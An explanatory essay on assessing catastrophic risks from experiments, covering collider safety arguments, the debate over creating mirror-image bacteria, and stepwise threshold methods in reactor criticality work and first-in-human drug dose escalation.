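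For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, regions of space that lasted this long would be rare, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Suppose it struck any given region once every billion years on average. Compared with a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang, the Earth's region would have had to survive for an extra 4.1 billion years:

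e⁻⁴·¹ ≈ 0.017

So, other things being equal, an observer would be about 60 times less likely to live on a planet that formed as late as ours. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less than about once every billion years. They then assumed that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, which put the risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion per year.

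Kent objected almost at once, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that a planet's formation date is not evidence about the risk of most disasters. A strangelet that passed through before the Earth existed, for example, would not have prevented the Earth from forming. The objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not the planet had formed. Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only for vacuum decay in the extended version of their paper, in which they thank Kent for spotting loopholes. Kent also pointed out that under the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review, the ratio of natural to collider collisions falls from 1,000 to 10. That weakens the limit for strangelets considerably. It matters much less for vacuum decay, where the ratio is far higher than 1,000.

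### What if the safety argument is wrong?

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom's correction appeared. Ord and colleagues use this to show a general problem. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, but people need to know the chance of disaster overall. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

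Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000:

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The overall risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A calculation that gave a lower probability would barely reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same chance of a flaw, the overall risk would still be about one in ten million.

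One in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance that a safety argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may do better, but the supernova argument for RHIC's safety needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

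The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. In their example, they raise it from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which brings the overall risk to one in a million without any change in the physics. For the LHC, they consider a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without a further argument.

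That seems too pessimistic. As Jaffe and colleagues point out, a gap in the cosmic-ray argument does not make strangelets any more likely to exist. A disaster would still require several things that physicists have other reasons to doubt. But many of those reasons come from the same theory of quarks, so we can't simply multiply the small probabilities together. The formula is most useful as a warning that we can learn almost nothing about the real risk from a figure such as 10⁻⁴⁰.

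Asking what kind of flaw is likely also helps. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones, a calculation error that a second team could have caught. To catch the error behind Castle Bravo, somebody had to question the model. Errors in theory are the hardest to find. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's rate of heat loss to estimate that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did so before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth from inside, and repeating his calculation would not have revealed the problem.

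Layered arguments such as Giddings and Mangano's help most if their layers would fail for different reasons, because a mistake shared by every layer could defeat them all. The same is true of the protections in Fouchier's laboratory.

### How small is small enough?

Even a perfect calculation would not settle how much risk to accept. Kent found that the physicists who reviewed RHIC had answered this question casually. In the first version of their review, they wrote that some of their limits left "a comfortable margin of error". Those limits allowed a chance of destroying the Earth of up to one in 10,000. They removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, which was still on Brookhaven's website in 2003.

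Kent's main point is that a tiny probability of an enormous loss can still be serious. With about 6 billion people alive at the time, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's limit of 1 in 50 million allowed for:

(2 × 10⁻⁸) × (6 × 10⁹) = 120 expected deaths

Nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called multiplying the two numbers "absurd", but insurers and safety regulators routinely do this kind of calculation. Kent adds that 120 is an upper limit and that the true figure may well be zero.

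For comparison, Kent used British rules on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. If every life counts equally, the equivalent limit for an accident that would kill everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or much lower if future generations count too.

This limit is probably too strict to use. If a safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion, and no review could show that. Kent replies that more theoretical work and some cautious early experiments could have considerably lowered the upper bounds on RHIC's risk. His other advice is easier to follow. He recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance, starting the research early, and involving experts who have no stake in the experiment. The RHIC reviewers calculated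 the risk first, and others then had to decide whether the result was good enough.

### When can people trust a theoretical answer?

The physics cases suggest four conditions for relying on a theoretical argument that an experiment is safe. The argument should use laws tested in similar circumstances, and it should replace unknown quantities with pessimistic limits. Other people should check it, preferably by a different method. Best of all, similar events should already have happened many times in nature without disaster. The LHC argument comes closest to meeting all four. LA-602 used pessimistic limits and eventually received an independent check, but it had no close natural precedent. Bravo's designers met only the first condition when they predicted the yield. The safety planners did better because they asked for an upper limit.

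Biologists can rarely meet these conditions. They have no equation that predicts from a virus's genes how easily it will spread between people. They can set a pessimistic limit by assuming that an altered virus would spread as well as the most contagious ones known, but this usually shows only that a pandemic is possible. Natural precedent is also less reassuring. Viruses constantly mutate and mix in animals, which has produced a great many combinations, including the influenza of 1918. Mirror life has no natural precedent, because nobody has ever found a mirror organism.

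## How have scientists assessed mirror life without making it?

Nobody has made a mirror organism, so scientists have assessed the danger through theory alone, using what they know about its parts. Many of them have concluded that nobody should make one.

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called *chirality*. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Living things recognise molecules largely by shape, so the mirror form often doesn't fit, just as a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, writes in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025) that mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because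 our enzymes cannot process it.

### From research goal to warning

Chemists reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and two other chemists soon pointed out that ordinary life might have no defence against a whole mirror organism. Hardly anyone followed this up. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) traces what happened next.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They were excited about mirror bacteria, which might manufacture new drugs and help biologists understand the origin of life. The NSF made a grant that year, and funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology. As with mousepox, the people planning the work were not those most likely to see the danger. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, later said that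 no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room. The chemists making mirror molecules and the biologists trying to build cells also did not know how much progress the other group had made.

Also in 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life. In February 2022, Esvelt described his growing worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not find a mistake, and neither could the leading ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists he consulted. Each told him that some part of the argument was new to them.

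As part of an organised investigation in late 2023 and early 2024, specialists were asked to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence if anyone built them. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried until he considered the early steps of the immune response, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. The cells that first detect bacteria use chiral receptors, so the body might not notice the infection in time to respond.

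In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Most of the 38 were sceptical of the danger at first. Katarzyna Adamala had shared the NSF grant of 2019, and Glass had spent much of the previous 20 years on related work. They had professional reasons to hope the danger wasn't real, which makes their change of mind more convincing.

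The assessment is still only a failed attempt to refute the concern about mirror life. An immunologist can point out a known defence that the others have overlooked, but discussion cannot reveal undiscovered defences. The organisers also chose whom to ask, and Open Philanthropy was involved from early on through its staff and funding. A sceptic could reasonably want a separate group to repeat the exercise.

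### Three links in the argument

Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria could evade much of the immune system, would find enough to eat, and would have few natural enemies that could kill them. If so, the bacteria could multiply inside people, animals and plants, and persist in the environment between infections. The article doesn't estimate how likely this is, and its main claim is that nobody can rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

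Experiments support the first link best. Immune cells normally cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces, which helps other cells produce antibodies, but mirror proteins resist being cut. In a 2026 conference talk, *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, Stamper reported that published studies generally show little or no response to mirror proteins from antibodies or T cells, the cells that coordinate much of the immune response. Traces of ordinary amino acids in the samples may have caused some of the weak responses in older studies, so the true response may be even weaker.

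But a bacterium contains much more than protein. In *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, Sweere (2026) lists defences that may still work, including complement, a group of blood proteins that attack microbes. Nobody knows how effective they would be. In *Mirror Image Biology*, a talk at the US National Academies, Kamat (2025) adds highly reactive forms of oxygen, which damage microbes of either handedness. Kamat also expects antibodies to remain useful, although these defences might work more slowly.

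James Smith leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that scientists involved in the warning helped set up. He points out that patients born without one important immune pathway often die young, so losing several pathways at once could be worse. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because some of the microbes that infect these patients are well adapted to living in people. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) explains in *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research* that a mirror bacterium would not have the specialised tools that many disease-causing bacteria use. It would cause disease simply by multiplying.

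The second link, the lack of natural enemies, rests mainly on inference. The inference is strongest for *phages*, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage relies on a bacterium's machinery to read its genes, and a mirror bacterium's machinery would not fit them. The response of single-celled predators that swallow bacteria whole is harder to predict, because there is no mirror bacterium to test them with. They might digest one badly, refuse it, or cope better than expected.

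To assess whether mirror bacteria could find food, biologists can study ordinary bacteria. *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. Chemical reactions work the same way when every molecule is reversed, so a mirror version should grow on them too. This symmetry is the part of the argument closest to a law of nature. Adamala and colleagues conclude that many environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients. It is less clear how well a mirror bacterium would compete with ordinary bacteria, which can eat many more of the nutrients available. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria for microbiologists, expects the first ones to be too fragile to survive outside carefully controlled conditions, but does not treat this as lasting protection.

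The recommendation does not depend on the three links being likely. Suppose a sceptic gives each of them only a 20% chance of being right, and treats them as independent:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

That is still almost a 1% chance of catastrophe if mirror bacteria got out, which is far more than the physicists in the collider disputes were willing to accept. All three links also depend on how much handedness matters to living things, so they are not really independent. If it matters more than the sceptic thinks, all three become more likely.

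The benefits of making mirror bacteria are small. Chemists can already make mirror molecules for drugs without them, and Adamala and colleagues found no important use that requires the bacteria. They also doubted that containment would be reliable enough, because laboratories have accidents and other people could repeat the work without the safeguards.

### What the critics say

Zhu's main objection is that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium has hundreds to thousands of components. In 2025 no laboratory had assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from separate molecules. Zhu compares imposing a moratorium now to banning alternating current long before anyone electrified a city.

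He also thinks restrictions would be bad for patients. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and provoke a milder immune response, so researchers are developing dozens of them as possible drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. Other mirror molecules could store information or help break down plastic.

These are good reasons to protect research on mirror molecules, but almost none of the benefits Zhu lists requires a living mirror cell. His doubts about whether such a cell can be made affect how soon governments need to act, but have little bearing on how dangerous the organism would be. Zhu accepts that some mirror organisms could be harmful because of the same properties that make mirror molecules useful as drugs, and he supports a ban on creating anything, of either handedness, that could endanger health or the environment.

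Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, does not expect mirror organisms soon and isn't sure they would be a threat. He told Ornes that they rank about 382nd on his list of ways humanity might come to harm. But he also says that the risk is very difficult to assess because so much is unknown, which makes it hard to see how he can rank it so low.

The most specific scientific objection concerns *glycans*, the sugar chains that coat cells. In a letter responding to the *Science* article, Ratmir Derda and other scientists pointed out that nature uses both mirror-image forms of sugars. Some ordinary microbes carry the rarer form, and the immune system can recognise it. A mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than experiments with mirror proteins suggest.

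This objection weakens the first link, because the best evidence for that link comes from proteins. It does not refute the link, because after recognising a microbe, immune cells must still kill it and, for a lasting response, process its proteins. Sweere counts some reactions to glycans among the defences that may survive, but considers their effectiveness uncertain. Researchers could test the objection without any living mirror cell, which makes it more useful than a general disagreement about how worried to be.

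### Would ordinary microbes keep mirror microbes out?

In *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, a group based mainly in Barcelona, used a mathematical model to study how a few mirror microbes would compete with established ordinary ones. They divided food into molecules without handedness, which both kinds of microbe can use equally well, and chiral molecules, which come in ordinary and mirror forms. Nature supplies a lot of the ordinary form and almost none of the mirror form, so the available chiral food mostly suits the ordinary microbes.

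One version is a closed system in which dead cells become food again. Before the newcomers arrive, the ordinary microbes have settled into a balance and grow exactly as fast as they die. In one of the examples, a tenth of the recycled material has no handedness, and mirror microbes use ordinary chiral food half as well as the residents do. A rare newcomer then grows at 55% of the residents' rate:

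0.1 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55

Suppose the residents grow and die at 20% a day. The newcomers grow at 11% a day, and what happens next depends on how fast they die:

| Newcomers' death rate | Change in their numbers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a day, the same as the residents | 11% − 20% = −9% a day | They disappear |
| 11% a day | 0 | Break-even |
| 5% a day, because few enemies can attack them | 11% − 5% = +6% a day | They double in about 12 days |

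The preprint also covers systems with a constant inflow of food, several competing species, a predator and an immune response. When mirror and ordinary microbes die at the same rate, the mirror microbes lose. Food without handedness gives neither an advantage, so the outcome depends on chiral (handed) food, and the ordinary microbes have nearly all of it.

The first version of *Ecological constraints to mirror life* concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to become widespread. The revised abstract says only that they might face severe limitations. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reported that, according to the new modelling, natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild.

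In July, six scientists, including Relman and Esvelt, welcomed the preprint's models but disputed its conclusions in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). The models in which mirror microbes fail to invade assume that handedness does not affect how fast microbes die, although the original warning was based on the expectation that it would. In surface water, living soil and animal tissue, phages, predators and immune cells do much of the killing, and their ability to kill a microbe depends on its handedness. When the preprint's models include this kind of killing, mirror microbes can invade. The preprint treats that result as a special case that applies mostly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues reply that strong predation is normal in many ecosystems.

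Agashe and colleagues also reject two supporting arguments. Pla-Mauri and colleagues take the absence of any hidden mirror life on Earth as a sign that it could not persist here. But evolution works in small steps and probably had no route to mirror life, so its ability to persist may never have been tested. In the collider case, by contrast, cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions countless times. Pla-Mauri and colleagues also suggest that diverse ecosystems resist invaders, but Agashe and colleagues answer that invasive species often establish themselves in the diverse ecosystems of the tropics.

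Pla-Mauri and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the July criticism, though they had already revised the preprint after earlier comments from the same critics. They state in their supplement that mirror microbes can outcompete natural ones if a lower death rate makes up for poorer feeding.

The critics are right about what the models show. In the example above, the newcomers need a death rate no more than a little over half the residents' rate, and if phages and predators cause most deaths, a mirror microbe's rate might easily be that low. But the critics haven't shown that it would be, because nobody has measured how well mirror microbes would feed or how many of their natural enemies would be unable to kill them. The model still improves on argument alone because it identifies the two quantities that matter most, and ecologists can narrow down one of them by measuring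 what kills ordinary bacteria in different places. Competition would also do little to protect human health, since healthy blood and organs contain almost no resident bacteria for mirror microbes to compete with.

### Where should the research stop?

Hardly any scientist now defends making a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, in BBC Science Focus, repeats Glass's remark that almost everyone agrees it is a very bad idea. Scientists disagree about work that has other uses but would also bring them closer to making a mirror organism.

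Much of the debate concerns the *ribosome*, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine faster than chemists can. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016, and in 2025 it was still years from succeeding. He expects it to produce only short proteins and thinks it would be far from a living cell. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because she thinks getting from there to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, told a National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

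| Proposed rule | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Make no mirror ribosome | Adamala, and perhaps Ellington |
| Make no complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Adamala and colleagues |
| Reconsider once someone assembles an ordinary living cell from its parts | Zhu |

Even people who signed the *Science* article differ on how to decide. Two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, wrote *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) with the sociologist John Evans and others. It proposes agreed points at which scientists would stop and deliberate before continuing. A response in the same publication, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, praises this as a procedure for legitimate researchers but objects that it neglects people who might want to cause a catastrophe. Such people would not stop to deliberate, and could use whatever legitimate researchers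 had published before stopping.

A checkpoint's usefulness depends on how much difficult work remains after it. Zhu's checkpoint leaves plenty of time to write rules if building a mirror cell would take decades after the first ordinary one is built, but it comes too late if the later steps are easy. Participants at the workshop disagreed about this, and nobody can settle it by experiment without doing some of the work toward a mirror cell. A temporary limit just short of a working mirror ribosome seems the better choice. It would hold back little research for as long as Zhu is right that the ribosome is years away, and it would still allow research on individual mirror molecules.

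Scientists could use that time to test non-living components. The workshop's participants suggested exposing animals, or small laboratory-grown tissues, to mirror components agreed on beforehand. They wanted to know how quickly the immune system would respond and what would happen after long or repeated exposure. Adamala and colleagues support such work as long as nobody produces a mirror bacterium or its key precursors.

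A strong response to mirror glycans would support Derda's objection and make the first link less likely. A weak response would strengthen the case for alarm. Neither result would show whether the body could destroy living mirror bacteria faster than they multiplied. Adamala and colleagues would lift their objection only for "compelling evidence" of safety. If component tests can never meet that standard, the evidence could come only from the organism itself, which the rule forbids making.

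Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, warned the workshop about this kind of rule. Scientists once called for a moratorium on heritable human gene editing until society reached a consensus, but never defined consensus. Charo thinks a moratorium without criteria for ending it amounts to a prohibition. A prohibition may be justified for mirror organisms, since they would have little benefit. But if a ribosome has medical uses, the people who set limits on the research should say what results would change those limits.

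### Official positions in 2026

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop without taking a position. Speakers saw great promise and few risks in mirror molecules. They said that significant evidence about self-replicating mirror cells was missing and called for a research agenda to narrow the disagreement among experts. The virologist Michael Imperiale offered questions for judging risky experiments, beginning with whether the work would clearly benefit humanity. Gerald Epstein of RAND, an American research organisation, objected that weighing benefits against risks is not enough if an experiment could credibly end multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify such an experiment.

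International bodies have been more willing to recommend restrictions. UNESCO has called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, though Charo notes that it has no means of enforcement. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the risks. According to Ornes, it warned that progress with mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to create. In the United States, the July 2026 policy rules out federal funding for mirror organisms.

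RAND published a full strategy the same month. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls for the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to seek joint restraint with China and other scientific powers. It favours openness because the materials and skills are spread around the world, which makes secrecy impractical and likely to breed mistrust. Publicity draws attention to the idea, but for now anyone it attracts would lack most of the necessary science.

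These positions do not independently confirm the danger. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies workshop, and Matthew Nicotra, one of the 38 signatories in *Science*, co-wrote RAND's strategy. Kalra and colleagues sensibly treat the earlier scientific assessment as sufficient reason to plan, but this means most of the policy rests on the same arguments.

In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, RAND's November introduction to the subject, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) write that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years. Zhu would use that time to adapt the rules as knowledge grows. In RAND's July strategy, Kalra and colleagues argue that this offers little protection, because there are few reliable early warning signs, and containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If the first mirror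 bacterium were as fragile as *Microbial Primer* expects, its escape might do no harm. But its creation would show everyone that mirror life was possible, and the people who made it would have learned how to do so.

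## How is a dangerous threshold approached in small steps?

Researchers who cannot calculate where a danger begins can sometimes approach it gradually, measuring after each step before deciding on the next. Nuclear physicists have done this since 1942, and doctors do something similar whenever they test a new drug in people. The method works when the measurements change predictably well before serious harm begins.

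### Counting neutrons

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials, so whether the reaction continues depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is 0.5, then 100 neutrons lead to 50, those lead to 25, and the reaction dies out. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself, which physicists call *criticality*, and above 1 it grows.

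Below the threshold, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of M neutrons:

M = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

M is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. The neutron count therefore rises steeply before the reaction can sustain itself, which warns operators. A steep curve is hard to extend by eye, so they plot 1/M, which equals 1 − k and falls to zero at the threshold.

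Suppose k is proportional to the amount of fuel. At 5 units of fuel, 1/M is 0.5, and at 7.5 units it is 0.25. A straight line through both points reaches zero at 10 units, the predicted threshold. If a safety rule allows operators to add at most half of the fuel predicted to remain before the threshold, they may add 1.25 units, bringing the total to 8.75. Then they measure again and draw a new line.

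Operators usually don't know how many neutrons their source emits. A US Department of Energy training handbook, *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), explains that they instead divide the initial count by the current count. This changes the scale of the graph but not the point where the line reaches zero.

At Sandia National Laboratories, engineers learn the method on a small assembly of fuel rods in a water tank. Harms (2011), in *Critical Experiment Training at Sandia*, gives the readings from one class, which used the halfway rule:

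| Rods loaded | Neutron count | Predicted threshold | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 836 | 6,130 | – | – |
| 895 | 9,237 | 1,011 | 953 |
| 950 | 15,377 | 1,033 | 991 |
| 989 | 24,647 | 1,054 | 1,021 |
| 1,022 | 48,744 | 1,056 | 1,039 |
| 1,039 | 98,406 | 1,056 | 1,047 |
| 1,047 | 165,607 | 1,059 | 1,053 |
| 1,055 | 626,813 | 1,058 | 1,056 |

The true threshold was just under 1,060 rods. The first prediction was about 50 rods too low, which is the safe direction, and the predictions improved as the class got closer. At 1,047 rods the halfway rule allowed six more, but the smallest step in the procedure was eight. A second step of eight would have taken the assembly past the threshold. *K-eff vs Fraction of Critical Mass* (Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues, 2014) describes the same difficulty at Los Alamos, where operators eventually find that even the smallest piece they can add is too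 much. They need an accurate prediction by then, because they can no longer shorten the step.

Predictions can also overestimate the distance to the threshold, which is dangerous. *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), another part of the Energy Department's handbook, describes operators starting a reactor by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons. Over the first two inches, the count rises only from 50 to 55 a second. A line through those two readings puts the threshold at 22 inches, but later readings put it at about 13. Under the halfway rule, operators at two inches could have gone straight to 12, only about an inch short of the threshold. The rule keeps them below the threshold as long as the predicted distance to it is less than twice the actual distance.

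Harms also describes an experiment in which the relationship reverses. The staff moved two halves of a fuel assembly towards each other under water, one row of rods at a time. The count rose from about 18,000 at six rows apart to 347,000 at three, and the line predicted criticality before they reached two. Instead the count fell to 28,000 by the time the halves touched. Bringing the halves together lets them exchange more neutrons, but it also removes the water between them, and that water slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. Somebody who started with the halves touching and pulled them three rows apart to be safe would have increased the count about twelvefold.

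### The first reactor

In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's group used the method to build the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the University of Chicago's football stands. They stacked graphite blocks and lumps of uranium in layers about four inches thick. Fermi (1952) explains in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that they measured the neutrons throughout construction to avoid reaching the threshold by accident. They needed no separate neutron source because uranium emits a few neutrons naturally.

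Fermi plotted a variation on 1/M. He divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron intensity at its centre, to allow for the intensity rising with size anyway. The result fell from 390 at 15 layers to 149 at 36, 25 at 51 and 9.5 at 54. A line through the last two readings reaches zero just before layer 56.

Well before that layer, the builders inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Once a day they carefully removed the strips to see how close they were to the threshold. They stopped building at layer 57, and on 2 December they withdrew the cadmium and let the reaction grow. It reached about half a watt before an automatic device pulled in the safety rods. Any one of the cadmium strips could also have stopped it.

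Fermi's group had planned a roughly spherical pile, but their measurements showed that it reached the threshold before they had finished the sphere. Fermi concluded that earlier experiments on smaller stacks had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. The finished pile's k was about 1.0006, so this error was several times the amount by which the pile exceeded the threshold of 1. Builders relying only on the earlier figures could have gone well past the threshold without expecting to.

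Fermi's group was still risking other people's safety. The pile stood in the middle of a large city and, according to the American Physical Society's history of the event (APS), had no radiation shielding or cooling system. The Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that Fermi had given assurances that an accident was very unlikely, but that the scientists could not be certain they could control the reaction.

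### Why the operators had time to react

Fermi's operators could control the pile by hand because its power doubled only about once a minute. Most neutrons from a splitting nucleus appear almost immediately, but about 0.65% come from the fragments seconds or even a minute later. Physicists had discovered these *delayed neutrons* in 1939.

This small fraction greatly lengthens the average time from one generation of neutrons to the next. In a worked example from *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, that time is 0.00005 seconds without delayed neutrons and 0.08 seconds with them. According to calculations in Brigham Young University's *Lecture 19 notes*, the power of a reactor with k = 1.001 would grow by 1.2% in one second with delayed neutrons, but 117-fold without them, which is faster than anyone could react.

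The protection disappears if k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed fraction, because the immediate neutrons can then sustain the reaction alone. This second threshold is at about k = 1.0065. Chicago Pile-1 reached 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from the first threshold to the second. Fermi's group could safely cross the threshold they were looking for because they already knew that a more dangerous one existed and roughly where it was.

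Experimenters today take more precautions when they study assemblies near criticality. Schlesser records in *Nuclear Criticality Safety* that experimenters at Los Alamos worked by hand until the second fatal accident, in 1946, and by remote control afterwards. At Sandia, everyone leaves the room before the staff fill the tank with water and stays out until they have drained it, because the fuel cannot sustain a reaction without the water.

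The industry standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000), accepts a higher chance of an accidental burst of radiation in such experiments than would be allowed in a power reactor. This is because the assemblies contain far less radioactive waste and stored energy, so shielding and simple rules can protect people. The standard also requires an independent review of each new programme of experiments, but reviewers cannot set every control in advance because the purpose of the experiment is often to find the right values.

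### Testing a drug in people for the first time

To learn how much of a new drug people can safely take, doctors start with a dose that animal tests suggest is very low. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2005 guidance describes the usual calculation for healthy volunteers. Researchers find the largest dose that caused no harm in animals, adjust it for body size, and divide by at least 10. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats, the adjustment gives about 8 for a person, and the first volunteer would receive no more than 0.8.

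The doctors then wait between doses. Often one volunteer receives the drug before the rest of the group, a precaution that European regulators strengthened after a disastrous trial in London in 2006. The next group gets a larger dose only if the previous group tolerated its dose well enough during the observation period. In cancer trials this period usually lasts three or four weeks.

Most cancer drugs are toxic, so those trials enrol patients and expect some serious side effects. Many use the *3+3 rule*:

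- Give three patients the same dose.
- If none has a serious side effect, move up to the next dose.
- If one does, give three more patients the same dose, and move up only if none of them has a serious side effect.
- If two or more patients have serious side effects, stop increasing the dose.

In a traditional schedule, the doses rise by 100%, then 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%. The steps shrink relative to the dose, much as they do under the halfway rule, but doctors fix them before the trial instead of calculating them from the latest results.

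If each patient independently has a probability *p* of a serious side effect, the chance of moving up is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has one. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three.

| Patients whom the dose would seriously harm | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
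| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

At a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients, the rule is almost as likely to lead to a higher dose as to stop the trial. If five doses would harm 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of patients, about 37% of trials would stop before trying the fourth dose, and about 31% would go on to the fifth. The rule is simple enough for any hospital to follow, and it usually stops a trial before a very toxic dose. But three or six patients provide little evidence, and the rule doesn't use results from the other doses.

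### Using all the results

In *Continual Reassessment Method* (1990), the statisticians John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed a way to choose each dose using the results from all earlier patients. Doctors first choose a target rate of toxicity, such as serious side effects in 20% of patients. They also choose a curve that relates dose to toxicity, with one unknown number that raises or lowers the curve. After each patient, they update their estimate of that number and give the next patient the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

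A simplified version with only two possible curves, equally likely at the start, shows how this works:

| Dose | Serious side effects if the drug is mild | Serious side effects if the drug is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% |

Suppose three patients take dose 2 and none has a serious side effect. This would happen 73% of the time with the mild drug and 27% of the time with the harsh one, so the chance that the drug is mild rises from 50% to 73%. The estimated toxicity is then about 17% at dose 2 and 28% at dose 3. Dose 2 is closer to the 20% target, so the next patients also get dose 2, whereas under the 3+3 rule they would get dose 3. If three more patients take dose 2 without a serious side effect, the estimates fall to 13% and 24%, and the trial moves to dose 3.

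The results at dose 2 have changed the estimate for dose 3 through the curve, even though nobody has taken dose 3 yet. This gets more information from each patient, but it makes the trial depend on the curve. If neither curve describes the real drug, six good results at dose 2 may be weak evidence about dose 3. The original method could also start patients on a fairly high dose, or skip a dose, based on the curve. Statisticians later added further protection by requiring trials to start at the lowest dose and forbidding them to skip doses.

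### The general method

Computer scientists have turned the same idea into an algorithm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers how to find the best setting for something without ever trying one that scores below a safety limit. One of its examples is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful.

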